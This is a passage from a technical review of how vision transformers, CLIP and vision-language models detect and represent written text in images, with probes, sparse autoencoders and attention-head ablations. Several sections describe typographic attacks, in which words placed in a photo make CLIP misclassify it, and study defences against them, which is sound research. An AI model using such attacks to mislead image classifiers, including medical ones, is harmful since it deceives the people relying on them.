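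Large patches did not reduce accuracy in an easier task. Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, trained four transformers to name 1,000 words. The two with 16-pixel patches named 98.2 and 99.9 per cent correctly, and the two with 32-pixel patches named 100 and 99.8 per cent. With so few words to choose from, a network can probably identify a word without some of the detail in its letters, but a network that transcribes every character needs that detail.

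### What the first layers add

The linear map that turns patches into vectors is the transformer's counterpart to a first layer of filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that the main components of this map resemble basis functions for the fine structure of a patch. Basis functions are simple patterns, such as gradients and stripes, that can be added together in the right amounts to approximate a more complicated picture.

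These patterns don't yet detect strokes, though they may look like edge filters. The map is linear, so reversing the contrast of a patch reverses the sign of its vector, apart from a constant. To respond the same way to black print on white and white print on black, the network needs a later nonlinear step, such as the small network that processes each token in the first layer.

The transformer also needs information about where each patch came from. If a b has its stem in one patch and its round bowl in the patch to the right, swapping the two patches makes a d. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so without position information the class token would end up the same for both letters. The network in the 2020 paper learned a position vector for every patch and added it to the patch's own vector. Neighbouring patches came to have similar position vectors, although nothing in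 the design specified which patches were neighbours.

Attention heads can use this to attend to nearby patches. In the lowest layers, some heads consistently did so, while others collected information from across the whole image. To attend mostly to one neighbour, a head must score it much higher than the other patches, because the head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a stem's token gives the patch to its right a score of 4 and the other 195 patches a score of 0. The neighbour then gets a weight of *e*<sup>4</sup>/(*e*<sup>4</sup> + 195), only 22 per cent. With a score of 8, it gets 94 per cent, and the head copies almost only the neighbour's content. A single head of this kind could combine information about a bowl and a stem in the first layer.

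### Lines, curves and positions

To find out what the layers represent, the 2025 study trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three transformers. One had learned to classify labelled photographs (the study calls it simply ViT), DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. The autoencoders keep only the *k* strongest features for each token:

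*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*))

Here *x* is the token's vector, *W* is a learned matrix and *b* is a learned constant. If *k* is 2 and the candidate features have strengths of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, the autoencoder keeps the two strongest and rebuilds *x* from them. The researchers used only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in *x*.

They then labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total. In a blind test, the researchers and 16 people without special training found the features in every layer easier to interpret than single units. Many early features respond in only a few patches of an image, sometimes in just one, so the researchers looked at the patches that activated each feature most as well as the images. Early layers had mostly colour and line features, and object features became more common in later layers. *What do Vision Transformers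 Learn?* (2022) found a similar progression with feature visualisation.

The second layer of ViT contained curve detectors. The researchers drew curves at different angles and found that each detector responded most strongly to a certain angle and that together they covered the full circle, much like the curve features of InceptionV1. But each test curve lay inside a single 16-pixel patch. A quarter circle of radius *r* measures about 1.41*r* from end to end, so it fits at any angle only if its radius is at most 11 pixels. The test therefore can't show whether these detectors also respond to larger curves that cross several patches, such as the bowl of a large b.

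The study also traced how such features form. It estimated the importance of a connection from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

(effect of *d* on the output) × (effect of *u* on *d*) × (*u* − *u*′)

where *u*′ is the median value of *u*. If a line feature is 4 above its median, adds 0.5 to a curve feature for each unit of its own activity, and the curve feature adds 2 to the output per unit, the connection has an importance of 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4. In ViT, colour contrasts in the first layer fed a line feature in the second, which fed a curve feature in the third. That curve feature and some line features then fed a detector for the upper half of a curve in the fourth. DINOv2 and CLIP had similar circuits. The resemblance to InceptionV1 is striking for such a different architecture, though these are selected examples.

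Other features responded to a place in the image, whatever it showed. The researchers found them by calculating how much a feature's activity reveals about position:

*I* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>p</sub> [*f*<sub>p</sub> log(*f*<sub>p</sub>/*f*) + (1 − *f*<sub>p</sub>) log((1 − *f*<sub>p</sub>)/(1 − *f*))]

Here *T* is the number of patches, *f*<sub>p</sub> is how often the feature is active at patch *p*, and *f* is how often it is active overall. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active in one row of a 14 × 14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26, while one that is equally active everywhere scores 0. The threshold was 0.05. Even a perfect detector for a single patch scores only 0.03, so the method is biased towards broader position features.

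Early position features often covered a particular row or column, and later ones were more diffuse. In one circuit, position features helped form a feature for the left side of an object. A network could use such a feature to represent that a stem is to the left of a bowl, but the study didn't test this on letters.

### Do any of the features respond to letters?

None of the study's 11 categories is for text, so the study gives no count of text features. However, several of its example circuits, each traced on a single photograph, include features that the researchers associated with writing. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

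| Model | Photograph | Features associated with the writing |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Street sign | Stripes (layer 0), diagonal lines (1), curves (2), letters and numerals (from 3) |
| ViT | Switch | Roman numerals (5 and 6) |
| DINOv2 | Scale | Printed text (1 to 5), then separate features for the logo and the numbers on the dial (6) |
| DINOv2 | Typewriter | Characters on the keys (9 and 10) |
| CLIP | Wall clock | Numbers (6) |

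The street sign example comes closest to an answer, because its features appear in the order that the stroke account predicts. But a feature for letters and numerals in general doesn't identify particular characters. It might respond equally to b and d, or to anything with the texture of print. The researchers also labelled the features by looking at the patches and images that activated each one most, and did not test this feature on different characters.

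The layer numbers vary widely, from 1 for the scale to 9 for the typewriter. This may be partly because the circuits show only the features that matter most for the object label. The characters on the typewriter keys could have been readable in much earlier layers, before they helped to identify a typewriter.

The circuits also leave out the arrangement of strokes, because the researchers averaged each feature's activity over all tokens. Suppose a stem feature has an activity of 1 in one patch, a bowl feature has an activity of 1 in the next, and both are inactive elsewhere. Over 196 patches, each feature averages 1/196, whether the stem is on the left, as in b, or on the right, as in d. A later feature might still register the difference, but the circuit couldn't show which patches that feature had combined or which attention heads had connected them.

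### Can a probe read a letter from a patch token?

Linear probes could show in which layer a vision transformer combines strokes. A researcher would place letters at known positions, train a classifier on each patch token in each layer, test it on new fonts and compare the result with an untrained transformer. The b and d from the earlier example would be a clear test if their bowls lay in the same patch and only the stems changed sides. At the input, the bowl's patch is identical for both letters, so a probe on its token can do no better than 50 per cent. If accuracy rises in a later layer, attention must have brought in information about the stem.

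A search found no studies that train character probes layer by layer on the patch tokens of CLIP, DINO-type or OCR encoders, although some may exist. Such probes are the missing evidence connecting curve features in transformers to their ability to read. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used the same method for object classes, training linear probes on every token of two vision transformers. One of these networks classified images by averaging its tokens, and by its last layers it made little difference which token a probe used. If information about letters spreads in the same way, a probe on a late layer might detect a "b" in the token for a blank patch. Researchers would therefore have to probe the early and middle layers to see where a letter first becomes readable.

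Tatariya and colleagues came closest, with two tests on PIXEL and on ViT-MAE, a transformer of the same design trained on photographs. In one, they shrank handwritten digits to 16 × 16 pixels, the size of a single patch, so the networks did not have to join strokes across patches. PIXEL's accuracy fell from the first layer onwards and was worse than ViT-MAE's in the lower layers. In the other test, a probe had to name the most frequent letter in a string of random words, with five possible answers. ViT-MAE did better in the lower layers and PIXEL in the higher ones.

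These results suggest that information about character shapes is available in the early layers, even in a transformer trained on photographs. But the group averaged all the patch vectors before applying the probe, so the tests can't show which patch carried the information. The group also didn't probe an untrained network, so the digit test in particular may mainly show that the first layers preserve the pixels.

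Other studies start from words and characters rather than strokes. *Dyslexify* (2025) decoded written words from CLIP's class token but did not probe its patch tokens. In vision-language models, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found that image tokens already carry linguistic information in a linear form when they enter the language model. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) used pairs of images that differed in one character and swapped the information that certain attention heads fetch from that character's position. In every pair the researchers kept, the model's output shifted towards the character in the other image. So the identity of a single character is present at its position in the image by the time these heads read it, but neither vision-language study shows which encoder layer it formed in.

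*One Image, No Tokens* (2026) trains an encoder to predict the Chinese character shown in each patch. This directly teaches the ability that a probe would test for, so the paper can't show whether other encoders develop that ability without being trained for it.

### How the two architectures compare

ViT and InceptionV1 develop detectors for small curves at about the same depth. ViT has them in its second layer, and InceptionV1 has tiny curve units in its third. InceptionV1's curve detectors lie mainly in its fifth layer, where Gorton found further ones, but these respond to much larger curves than those in the ViT test, which had to fit into a patch. The third-layer units are therefore a fairer comparison.

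Vision transformers and InceptionV1 differ more in how they join parts. InceptionV1's fixed weights show where each small curve must lie along a larger one, but a transformer's attention weights change with the image. The 2025 study bypassed the attention heads to keep its circuits small, so it is unknown whether transformers join curves along tangents as InceptionV1 does.

Some evidence suggests that transformers combine letters differently from convolutional networks. Yin and colleagues compared four transformers with seven convolutional networks trained on the same words, using data from experiments in which people glimpsed a string of letters just before a word. Compared with an unrelated string, one like "desgin" made people recognise DESIGN 31 milliseconds faster on average, while one like "dzbtkn" helped by only 2 milliseconds. For 28 kinds of string, the group measured how similar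 the string and its word looked to each network in its second-to-last layer, then compared the results with the human data using a rank correlation called τ. The convolutional networks reached a τ of 0.49 to 0.71, which means, if there are no ties, that they ordered 75 to 86 per cent of pairs the same way people did. The transformers reached only 0.25 to 0.38, or 63 to 69 per cent, although they named words about as accurately. The difference is in how the networks represent whole strings, and it may have nothing to do with strokes.

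The causal evidence also differs. For InceptionV1, it comes from the hand-built replica of the curve detectors, whereas the 2025 study removed features from transformers. When it removed a circuit's features in one layer, the activity of the circuit's later features fell by about 54 per cent on average, compared with 31 to 36 per cent in random circuits. The study used 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged over circuits of many sizes, so the figure is weak evidence about any one circuit, such as the one for the street sign.

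The researchers came closest to ablating text when they removed a feature for graffiti, which ViT had learned to associate with freight cars, along with six other misleading features, such as one for the label on a hard disc. The network then became better at telling photographs that contained only the misleading detail from photographs of the real object. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. The network had therefore been using these features, but it could have used graffiti as a texture without distinguishing individual letters.

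Researchers could block attention between the patches that hold the stem and the bowl of the letter b. If a probe on the bowl's token could then no longer tell b from d, the direct connection between the two patches would be necessary. If the probe still could, the information might have travelled through a third patch.

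## Where does CLIP pick up the words written in an image?

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, offers another way to study reading in transformers. It has a text encoder and an image encoder, which can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and each encoder turns its input into a vector. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of captions such as "an image of a dog" and chooses the most similar caption. In the vision transformer version, the class token has to summarise whatever in an image might match a caption, and that often includes writing.

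### Why captions reward reading

CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet. Training brings the vector of each picture closer to that of its own caption and moves it away from the vectors of other captions. For picture *i* in a batch, the loss is

*L*<sub>i</sub> = −log(exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>))

where *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a constant. A second loss does the same for each caption and all the pictures.

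Suppose a batch has two photographs of identical bottles, one labelled OIL and the other VINEGAR, with captions that name the contents. If the image encoder ignores the print, both captions get the same score for each picture, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If it uses the print and the correct caption scores 3 points higher than the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.05. The training data doesn't label individual letters, but reading the print still lowers the loss. The network could also tell these two words apart by their length, so it only has to learn to read well enough to match the images with their captions.

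Writing in photographs also often names the thing next to it, as on packets, shop signs and labels. A network that treats the printed word "peas" as evidence of peas will therefore usually be right. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suspect that CLIP confuses objects with their written names because the two often appear together.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

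Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, according to the notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The group examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models and found what they called multimodal neurons, units that respond to a concept in several forms. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a unit for people in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but barely to drawings of faces or to text.

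Goh and colleagues think such units are a natural result of learning from captions. Text encoders tend to represent abstract topics, so the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts to match them. The group also looked at an earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict text instead of matching it with images, and its features seemed quite similar. This suggests that the captions matter more than the particular loss function.

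The group checked 50 units from this layer and could interpret 76 per cent of them. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and 6 per cent remained unexplained. Many concepts had no unit of their own. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no "San Francisco" unit and assumed that the network represents the city in a more distributed way.

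A few units in the same layer respond to spelling rather than meaning. One detects the ending "-ing", and its response depends roughly on how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a string into "ing". "Ink" is one change away and "oak" is three. The unit tolerates different font sizes and rotated text, so it comes fairly close to a recogniser for a group of letters. Goh and colleagues suspect that such units help the network represent words it can't fully read.

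Because CLIP uses writing as evidence, writing can mislead it. In a typographic attack, someone places a word in the image so that the model classifies the image by the word instead of the object. A handwritten note in a photograph can be enough to cause this error. When the group wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

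OpenAI explains these attacks by multimodal neurons. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding text that excites this unit. The attacks are good evidence that CLIP uses written text in its answers, but weaker evidence that it does so through this one unit, because the added text also affects many others. A test of the unit's role would hold it at its usual value while the text is in the picture and check whether CLIP still classifies the dog as a piggy bank.

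### Separating the word from the picture

The same units respond to a spider and to the word "spider", but CLIP's image vector for a written word only loosely resembles its vector for the thing the word names. Materzyńska and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a vision transformer, using only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of words, such as a photograph of a playground with a picture of the word "playground". It chose the right word for 15.6 per cent of photographs from 365 kinds of place, where chance is about 0.3 per cent, and for 10.6 per cent of photographs from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where chance is 0.1 per cent. With typed labels and the text encoder, the model got 37.3 and 56.7 per cent right.

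The group then gave CLIP pictures of random strings, three to eight letters long, and had it find the matching typed string among 20,000. It succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time, against 76.4 per cent for real words. CLIP had almost certainly never seen these strings, so it couldn't match them by meaning or by the familiar shape of a whole word. It must have registered at least some of the letters. It didn't necessarily register them all, because three letters in known places have 26<sup>3</sup> = 17,576 possible combinations, enough to narrow 20,000 random strings down to about one.

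To separate spelling from visual content, the group trained a matrix *W* that maps CLIP's vector of 512 numbers to a shorter one. A penalty on ‖*I* − *WW*<sup>T</sup>‖ keeps the matrix close to orthogonal, so it selects directions without stretching them. The "learn to spell" version brings pictures of strings closer to the same strings typed as text and weakens the match between photographs and their class names. The "forget to spell" version does the opposite.

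A layer could keep a written word separate from the object it names even if some of its units are multimodal and respond to both. In an invented example, unit A responds with 5 to both a picture of a spider and the word "spider", while unit B responds with 0 to the picture and 4 to the word. Unit A's response doesn't distinguish the two. But the direction A − 1.25 × B gives 5 for the picture and 5 − 5 = 0 for the word, and the direction B alone gives 0 for the picture and 4 for the word.

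The "learn to spell" matrix worked best with only 64 dimensions. With it, CLIP found the right nonsense string 88.2 per cent of the time in this test, up from 61.9 per cent, but could classify almost no photographs. With the 256-dimension "forget to spell" matrix, CLIP found the right string only 0.1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 33.0 to 40.6 per cent on photographs with added words, but fell from 56.7 to 50.4 per cent on ordinary photographs.

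The group also took 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4 per cent of them, and in 77.2 per cent with the "forget to spell" matrix, which was trained only on computer-printed text. This is fairly strong evidence that the discarded directions represent written words in general, not just a few fonts. But all of these tests use the encoder's final vector, so they can't show which layer picks up the words.

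### When the word reaches the class token

*Dyslexify* looked for that layer in five versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available reproduction of CLIP (ViT-B, L, H, G and bigG, from smallest to largest). The researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At each layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the printed word.

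The object probe's accuracy rose gradually with depth. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 per cent accuracy at the final layer in all five models. The word probe only had to choose among a limited set of class names, printed in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial, so its high score doesn't mean that the class token holds every letter.

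The researchers also measured the probes' accuracy before and after each part of a layer. Accuracy generally rose after the attention heads and fell after the MLP, the small network that processes each token separately. The rise is nearly inevitable because the class token can receive information from the patches only through attention, while the MLP can only transform information already in the token.

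The meaning of the fall after the MLP is less clear. The study suggests that the MLP compresses or removes information, and supports this with a measure of how many dimensions the class token uses. The measure counts the principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation. For example, if four components account for 60, 30, 7 and 3 per cent of the variation, the count is 3, because the first two cover only 90 per cent and the first three cover 97 per cent. In ViT-B the count mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLP, especially in layers 3 to 7, though two late MLPs raised it and the last attention block lowered it.

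The count can fall without the token losing any information. If the MLP raises the first variation from 6 to 30 and leaves the others alone, the first two components cover 97 per cent and the count falls to 2, but the token still holds everything it held before. So the MLP may remove the written word, or it may only make the word harder for a linear probe to find.

### Finding the heads that carry text

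A sharp rise in the word probe's accuracy could come from many heads or from a few. To find out, the researchers gave each head a typographic attention score, which measures how much of its attention to the image falls on writing. They added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little. For a given head, the score is

*T* = Σ<sub>x</sub> [Σ<sub>t in text</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) / Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>(*x*)]

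where *a*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the weight with which the class token attends to patch *t* in image *x*. The sums over *t* leave out the weight the class token gives to itself. If a head gives 0.5 to the class token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.2 to the other patches, the image adds 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to the score.

Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers with these heads. The text was always at the bottom, though, so a head that attends to the bottom of every image would also score highly.

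The study therefore tested the heads by ablation, starting with the highest-scoring one. A program set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and left its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. It selected a head only if removing it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. It stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 1 percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

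| Model | Heads removed | Misleading text, before | Misleading text, after | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

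The program never removed more than 10.1 per cent of the heads. Accuracy on images with misleading text rose by as much as 22.06 percentage points, in ViT-G, and no model lost as much as 1 point on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The losses were slightly larger on two other sets of ordinary images, where ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food.

The program chose the heads for their effect on printed text of the same kind, so results on other text are more informative. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of handwritten notes, removing the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. The study also tested the method on a version of CLIP that doctors might use to examine skin lesions. On one collection of images, misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and removing the text heads raised it to 81.4 per cent.

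Removing these heads reduced the models' ability to read but did not eliminate it. When the models had to match a picture of a word with the right entry in a short list, accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent for ViT-B and from 74.8 to 54.5 per cent for bigG. Some information about the text still reaches the class token by other routes, particularly in the larger models.

A comparison with blurring suggests the same. The researchers used another program to find and blur the text in each image before passing the image to CLIP. On the images with misleading text, ViT-B's accuracy was 68.5 per cent with blurring, hardly better than the 66.8 per cent after the ablation. The attack's remaining effect on ViT-B may therefore come largely from the letters covering part of the object. ViT-G reached 79.6 per cent with blurring but only 68.8 per cent after the ablation, so its remaining heads probably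 still passed on a good deal of text.

### Shifting a head's attention

Setting a head to zero removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to text. The study also used a gentler intervention that changes only where the head gets its information. It fixes the class token's attention to itself at a chosen value α and rescales its attention to the patches:

*a*′<sub>class</sub> = α

*a*′<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α) × *a*<sub>t</sub> / Σ<sub>u</sub> *a*<sub>u</sub>

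Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the class token, 0.45 to a patch with text and 0.15 to a patch with the object. If α is 0.8, the patches share the remaining 0.2 in the same 3:1 ratio, so the text patch gets 0.15 and the object patch gets 0.05. If α is 1, the head copies nothing from the patches.

The written word had less influence on the answer when the researchers raised α in the selected heads, and more when they lowered it. One figure caption in *Dyslexify* reverses this, but according to the equation and the main text, more weight on the class token weakens the word's influence. This is good causal evidence that the heads bring text from the patches to the class token, because the intervention reduces what they copy from the patches without turning them off.

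The heads seem to make a similar adjustment themselves. In ViT-B, the head with the highest typographic score is in layer 6, near the middle of the network. It gives more of its attention to the patches when an image contains text and more to the class token when it doesn't. If one picks a photograph with added text and another without, the head's total attention to the patches is higher for the first about 89 per cent of the time. Some ordinary photographs also drew a lot of attention to the patches, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in them. So the head responds to more than the artificial labels, and it doesn't attend only to the bottom of the image.

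### What do the heads pass on?

A head can attend strongly to a patch with text and still copy something else from it, such as the colour of the sign. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, make this objection to the attention score and look at the heads' outputs instead. They trained sparse dictionaries on the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP models. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to a single head:

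*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *W*<sub>h</sub>*x*<sub>h</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>h</sub> are the outputs of the *h* heads in a layer, and the formula leaves out a constant. A shared decoder uses the 128 strongest features to predict what the heads together add to the residual stream. The training needs images but no labels.

The group used two scores to separate text heads from object heads. One is the Clarity Score, the average pairwise similarity between CLIP's vectors for the images that most activate a feature. Three pictures of Siamese cats might have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a score of 0.8. A camera lens, a book cover and a watermarked landscape that share only some lettering might have similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.2. A low average Clarity Score across a head's features suggests a text head.

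The other score, the normalised Text Attribution Score, measures whether a feature depends on the patches with text. The group adds words to a known part of each image and calculates for every token *t*

*a*<sub>t</sub>(*g*<sub>t</sub> − *b*)

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight, *g*<sub>t</sub> is how strongly the content copied from that token activates the feature, and *b* is the average of *g* over all tokens, weighted by attention. The score is the average positive value in the text patches divided by the sum of that average and the corresponding average for the other patches. It runs from 0 to 1.

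Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.4 to a text patch, 0.4 to an object patch and 0.2 to the class token, with *g* values of 5, 1 and 0. Then *b* = 2 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.4. The text patch gets 0.4 × (5 − 2.4) = 1.04, the object patch gets a negative value, and the score is 1. If the two patches swap *g* values, the score is 0. The typographic attention score is 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the attention weights.

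The two scores use quite different measurements, but they largely picked out the same text heads in the late layers of all five models. The group then fixed α at 1 in the selected heads, so that the class token copied nothing from the patches there. They tested this on four sets of images. Three mostly show objects with misleading notes. For the fourth, an image-editing program added neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and other kinds of lettering to photographs. The table gives the accuracy on objects, averaged over the five models.

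| How the heads were chosen | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads changed | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Typographic attention score | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The second row comes from the group's own run of the older method. The results published in *Dyslexify* are somewhat better, and their average of 72.2 per cent on PAINT is slightly higher than the average with either new score. The largest single gain was in ViT-H, where using the Clarity Score raised accuracy on Disentangling, the set of handwritten notes from 2022, from 39.4 to 86.2 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 point except in bigG, which lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. A version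 that silences a head only when its output is unusually large reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

Any intervention on late heads might change the balance between word and object, so the group also silenced 20 random sets of late heads per model, each the same size as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On average, this changed accuracy on images with added text by −5.1 to +7.9 points, and it did much more harm on ordinary images. In every model, silencing the chosen heads worked better than silencing any random set. In bigG, though, silencing the best random set added 12.6 points and silencing the chosen set added 12.8, so the choice of heads mattered less there than the averages suggest.

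The dictionaries weren't essential for finding the heads. A simpler gradient calculation with no dictionary predicted the effect of silencing each head slightly better than the Text Attribution Score did. But the Clarity Score, which needs no added text, worked much worse when the group replaced the heads' separate dictionaries with one for the whole layer, because the shared dictionary's features mixed information from different heads.

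### Writing in general or particular words?

Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with unreadable, scrambled letter shapes. The Text Attribution Score ranked the heads in a similar order as it had with real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. The score therefore finds heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B, replacing the text with a solid or blank border still gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects fairly well, so some of that model's "text heads" may respond to borders in general.

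A head can select patches because they look like writing and still copy information that differs from word to word. When the group added 100 different words to the images, many of the text features in these heads responded most strongly to one particular word. In the last layer of ViT-B, for 69 per cent of these features, at least half of the ten images that activated them most carried the same word. With 100 words, this would hardly ever happen by chance. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for one word also responds to that word in a very different font, as a character recogniser would have to.

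The top text head that *Dyslexify* found in ViT-B is in layer 6, but Liu and colleagues undid most of the attack by changing only the last fifth of the layers. The class token probably receives text several times, and the text that a probe can read from it in the middle of the network may affect the final label less than what the last heads add.

### Recognising text and transferring it

The sharp rise in the word probe's accuracy shows when text information reaches the class token, but the network may have recognised the text earlier, in the patch tokens. If a patch token encoded a word's identity in layer 3 and no head copied it to the class token until layer 7, the class token probe would fail up to layer 6. The curve would look the same if the patch token encoded the word's identity only in layer 6.

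The patch tokens must contain some information about text before the heads copy it to the class token. A head's attention weights depend on the content of the tokens, so the head in layer 6 could attend to patches with writing only if their tokens already differed from those of other patches. These tokens must also differ from one word to another, or the class token could not receive information from them about which word is in the image.

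But no single patch token needs to contain the whole word. A head adds up what it copies from each token, *Vx*<sub>t</sub>, weighted by its attention *a*<sub>t</sub>. A probe with the weights *w* therefore receives

*w* · Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>*Vx*<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>(*w* · *Vx*<sub>t</sub>)

which is a sum of separate contributions from the patches. Suppose the word CAT lies across two patches, one with CA and the other with T, and the probe's score for CAT goes up by 1 for each of these parts. The score is then 2 for CAT, 1 for CAR and 1 for HAT. The class token can identify the word even though neither patch token could. In that case, the network would put the word together at the moment of transfer, out of letters or fragments it had recognised earlier.

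If each patch held a single letter, such a sum could not distinguish FORM from FROM unless the patch tokens also marked the letters' positions. The class names in the experiment rarely differed only in letter order, so a probe could have scored 99 per cent without information about that order. Probing the patch tokens themselves could distinguish these possibilities, but that experiment is missing for transformers in general.

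The ablations also leave the question open. *Dyslexify* changes only what the heads write to the class token, and warns that text may still get through in systems that also use the patch tokens. Many vision-language models use patch tokens, and OCR heads in the language model can then get the text directly from them. Liu and colleagues tested a stronger intervention on the image encoders of three families of such models, setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by only about 1 to 2.5 points. In InternVL3.5 it hardly changed, which suggests that the text reached the language model without these heads.

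## Where does seen text become language in a vision-language model?

CLIP has to fit any text it recognises into one summary vector. A vision-language model can pass the patch tokens themselves to a language model, so information about the text can stay in the tokens for that part of the image until the model uses it. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, so the print on a sign has to be converted into such tokens somewhere between the patches and the answer. Researchers have placed this point at the very beginning of the language model, in the middle and near the end.

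### From image to prompt

Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, describe the usual path. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. A small network called a connector then projects these vectors, which means that it maps them into the space of the language model's own word vectors. The resulting image tokens join the tokens of the user's question, and every layer updates the whole sequence:

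[*U*<sub>l</sub>; *W*<sub>l</sub>] = Φ<sub>l</sub>([*U*<sub>l−1</sub>; *W*<sub>l−1</sub>])

*U* stands for the image tokens, *W* for the text tokens and Φ<sub>l</sub> for layer *l*. While the model writes its answer, attention heads in any layer can copy information about the written word from the image tokens to the text tokens.

Some models, such as Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, insert the image features once, at the input. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which adds features from layers 8, 16 and 24 of the vision encoder to layers 0, 1 and 2 of the language model.

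The encoder layer that supplies the features also matters. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared shallow, middle and deep layers of CLIP encoders. Deep layers were essential for reading text, while shallow and middle layers worked much better for counting and locating objects. This may mean that text becomes usable only late in the encoder, but deep features could also help simply because they are closer to the language of captions.

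### Painting out the text

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers that a language model needs for reading. They used photographs with signs, labels and screens from a dataset called EgoTextVQA, and made a copy of each in which a program had painted over the text. For each layer, they subtracted the activations for the painted copy from those for the original:

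Δ*h* = *h*<sub>original</sub> − *h*<sub>painted</sub>

They did this for 315 photographs and calculated the principal components of the differences. They then gave the model new photographs and removed the first *N* components from the residual stream:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ<sub>i</sub> (*h* · *p*<sub>i</sub>)*p*<sub>i</sub>

If *h* is (6, 2, 3) and the only component is (1, 0, 0), removing that component leaves (0, 2, 3). The removal affected every image, question and answer token.

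At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component accounted for 72.9 per cent of the variance in the differences. This figure describes only the differences, not the model's reading ability or everything the layer represents. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to whole activations instead of differences, in another version of Qwen3-VL-4B, and the first component accounted for only 24.6 per cent of the variance at layer 14.

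A single direction can hardly distinguish thousands of words, though it could encode how much text there is. When Steinberg and Gal removed only the first component at layer 17, reading accuracy fell by 32.0 percentage points. It fell by 53.6 points when they removed five components and by 54.6 when they removed ten.

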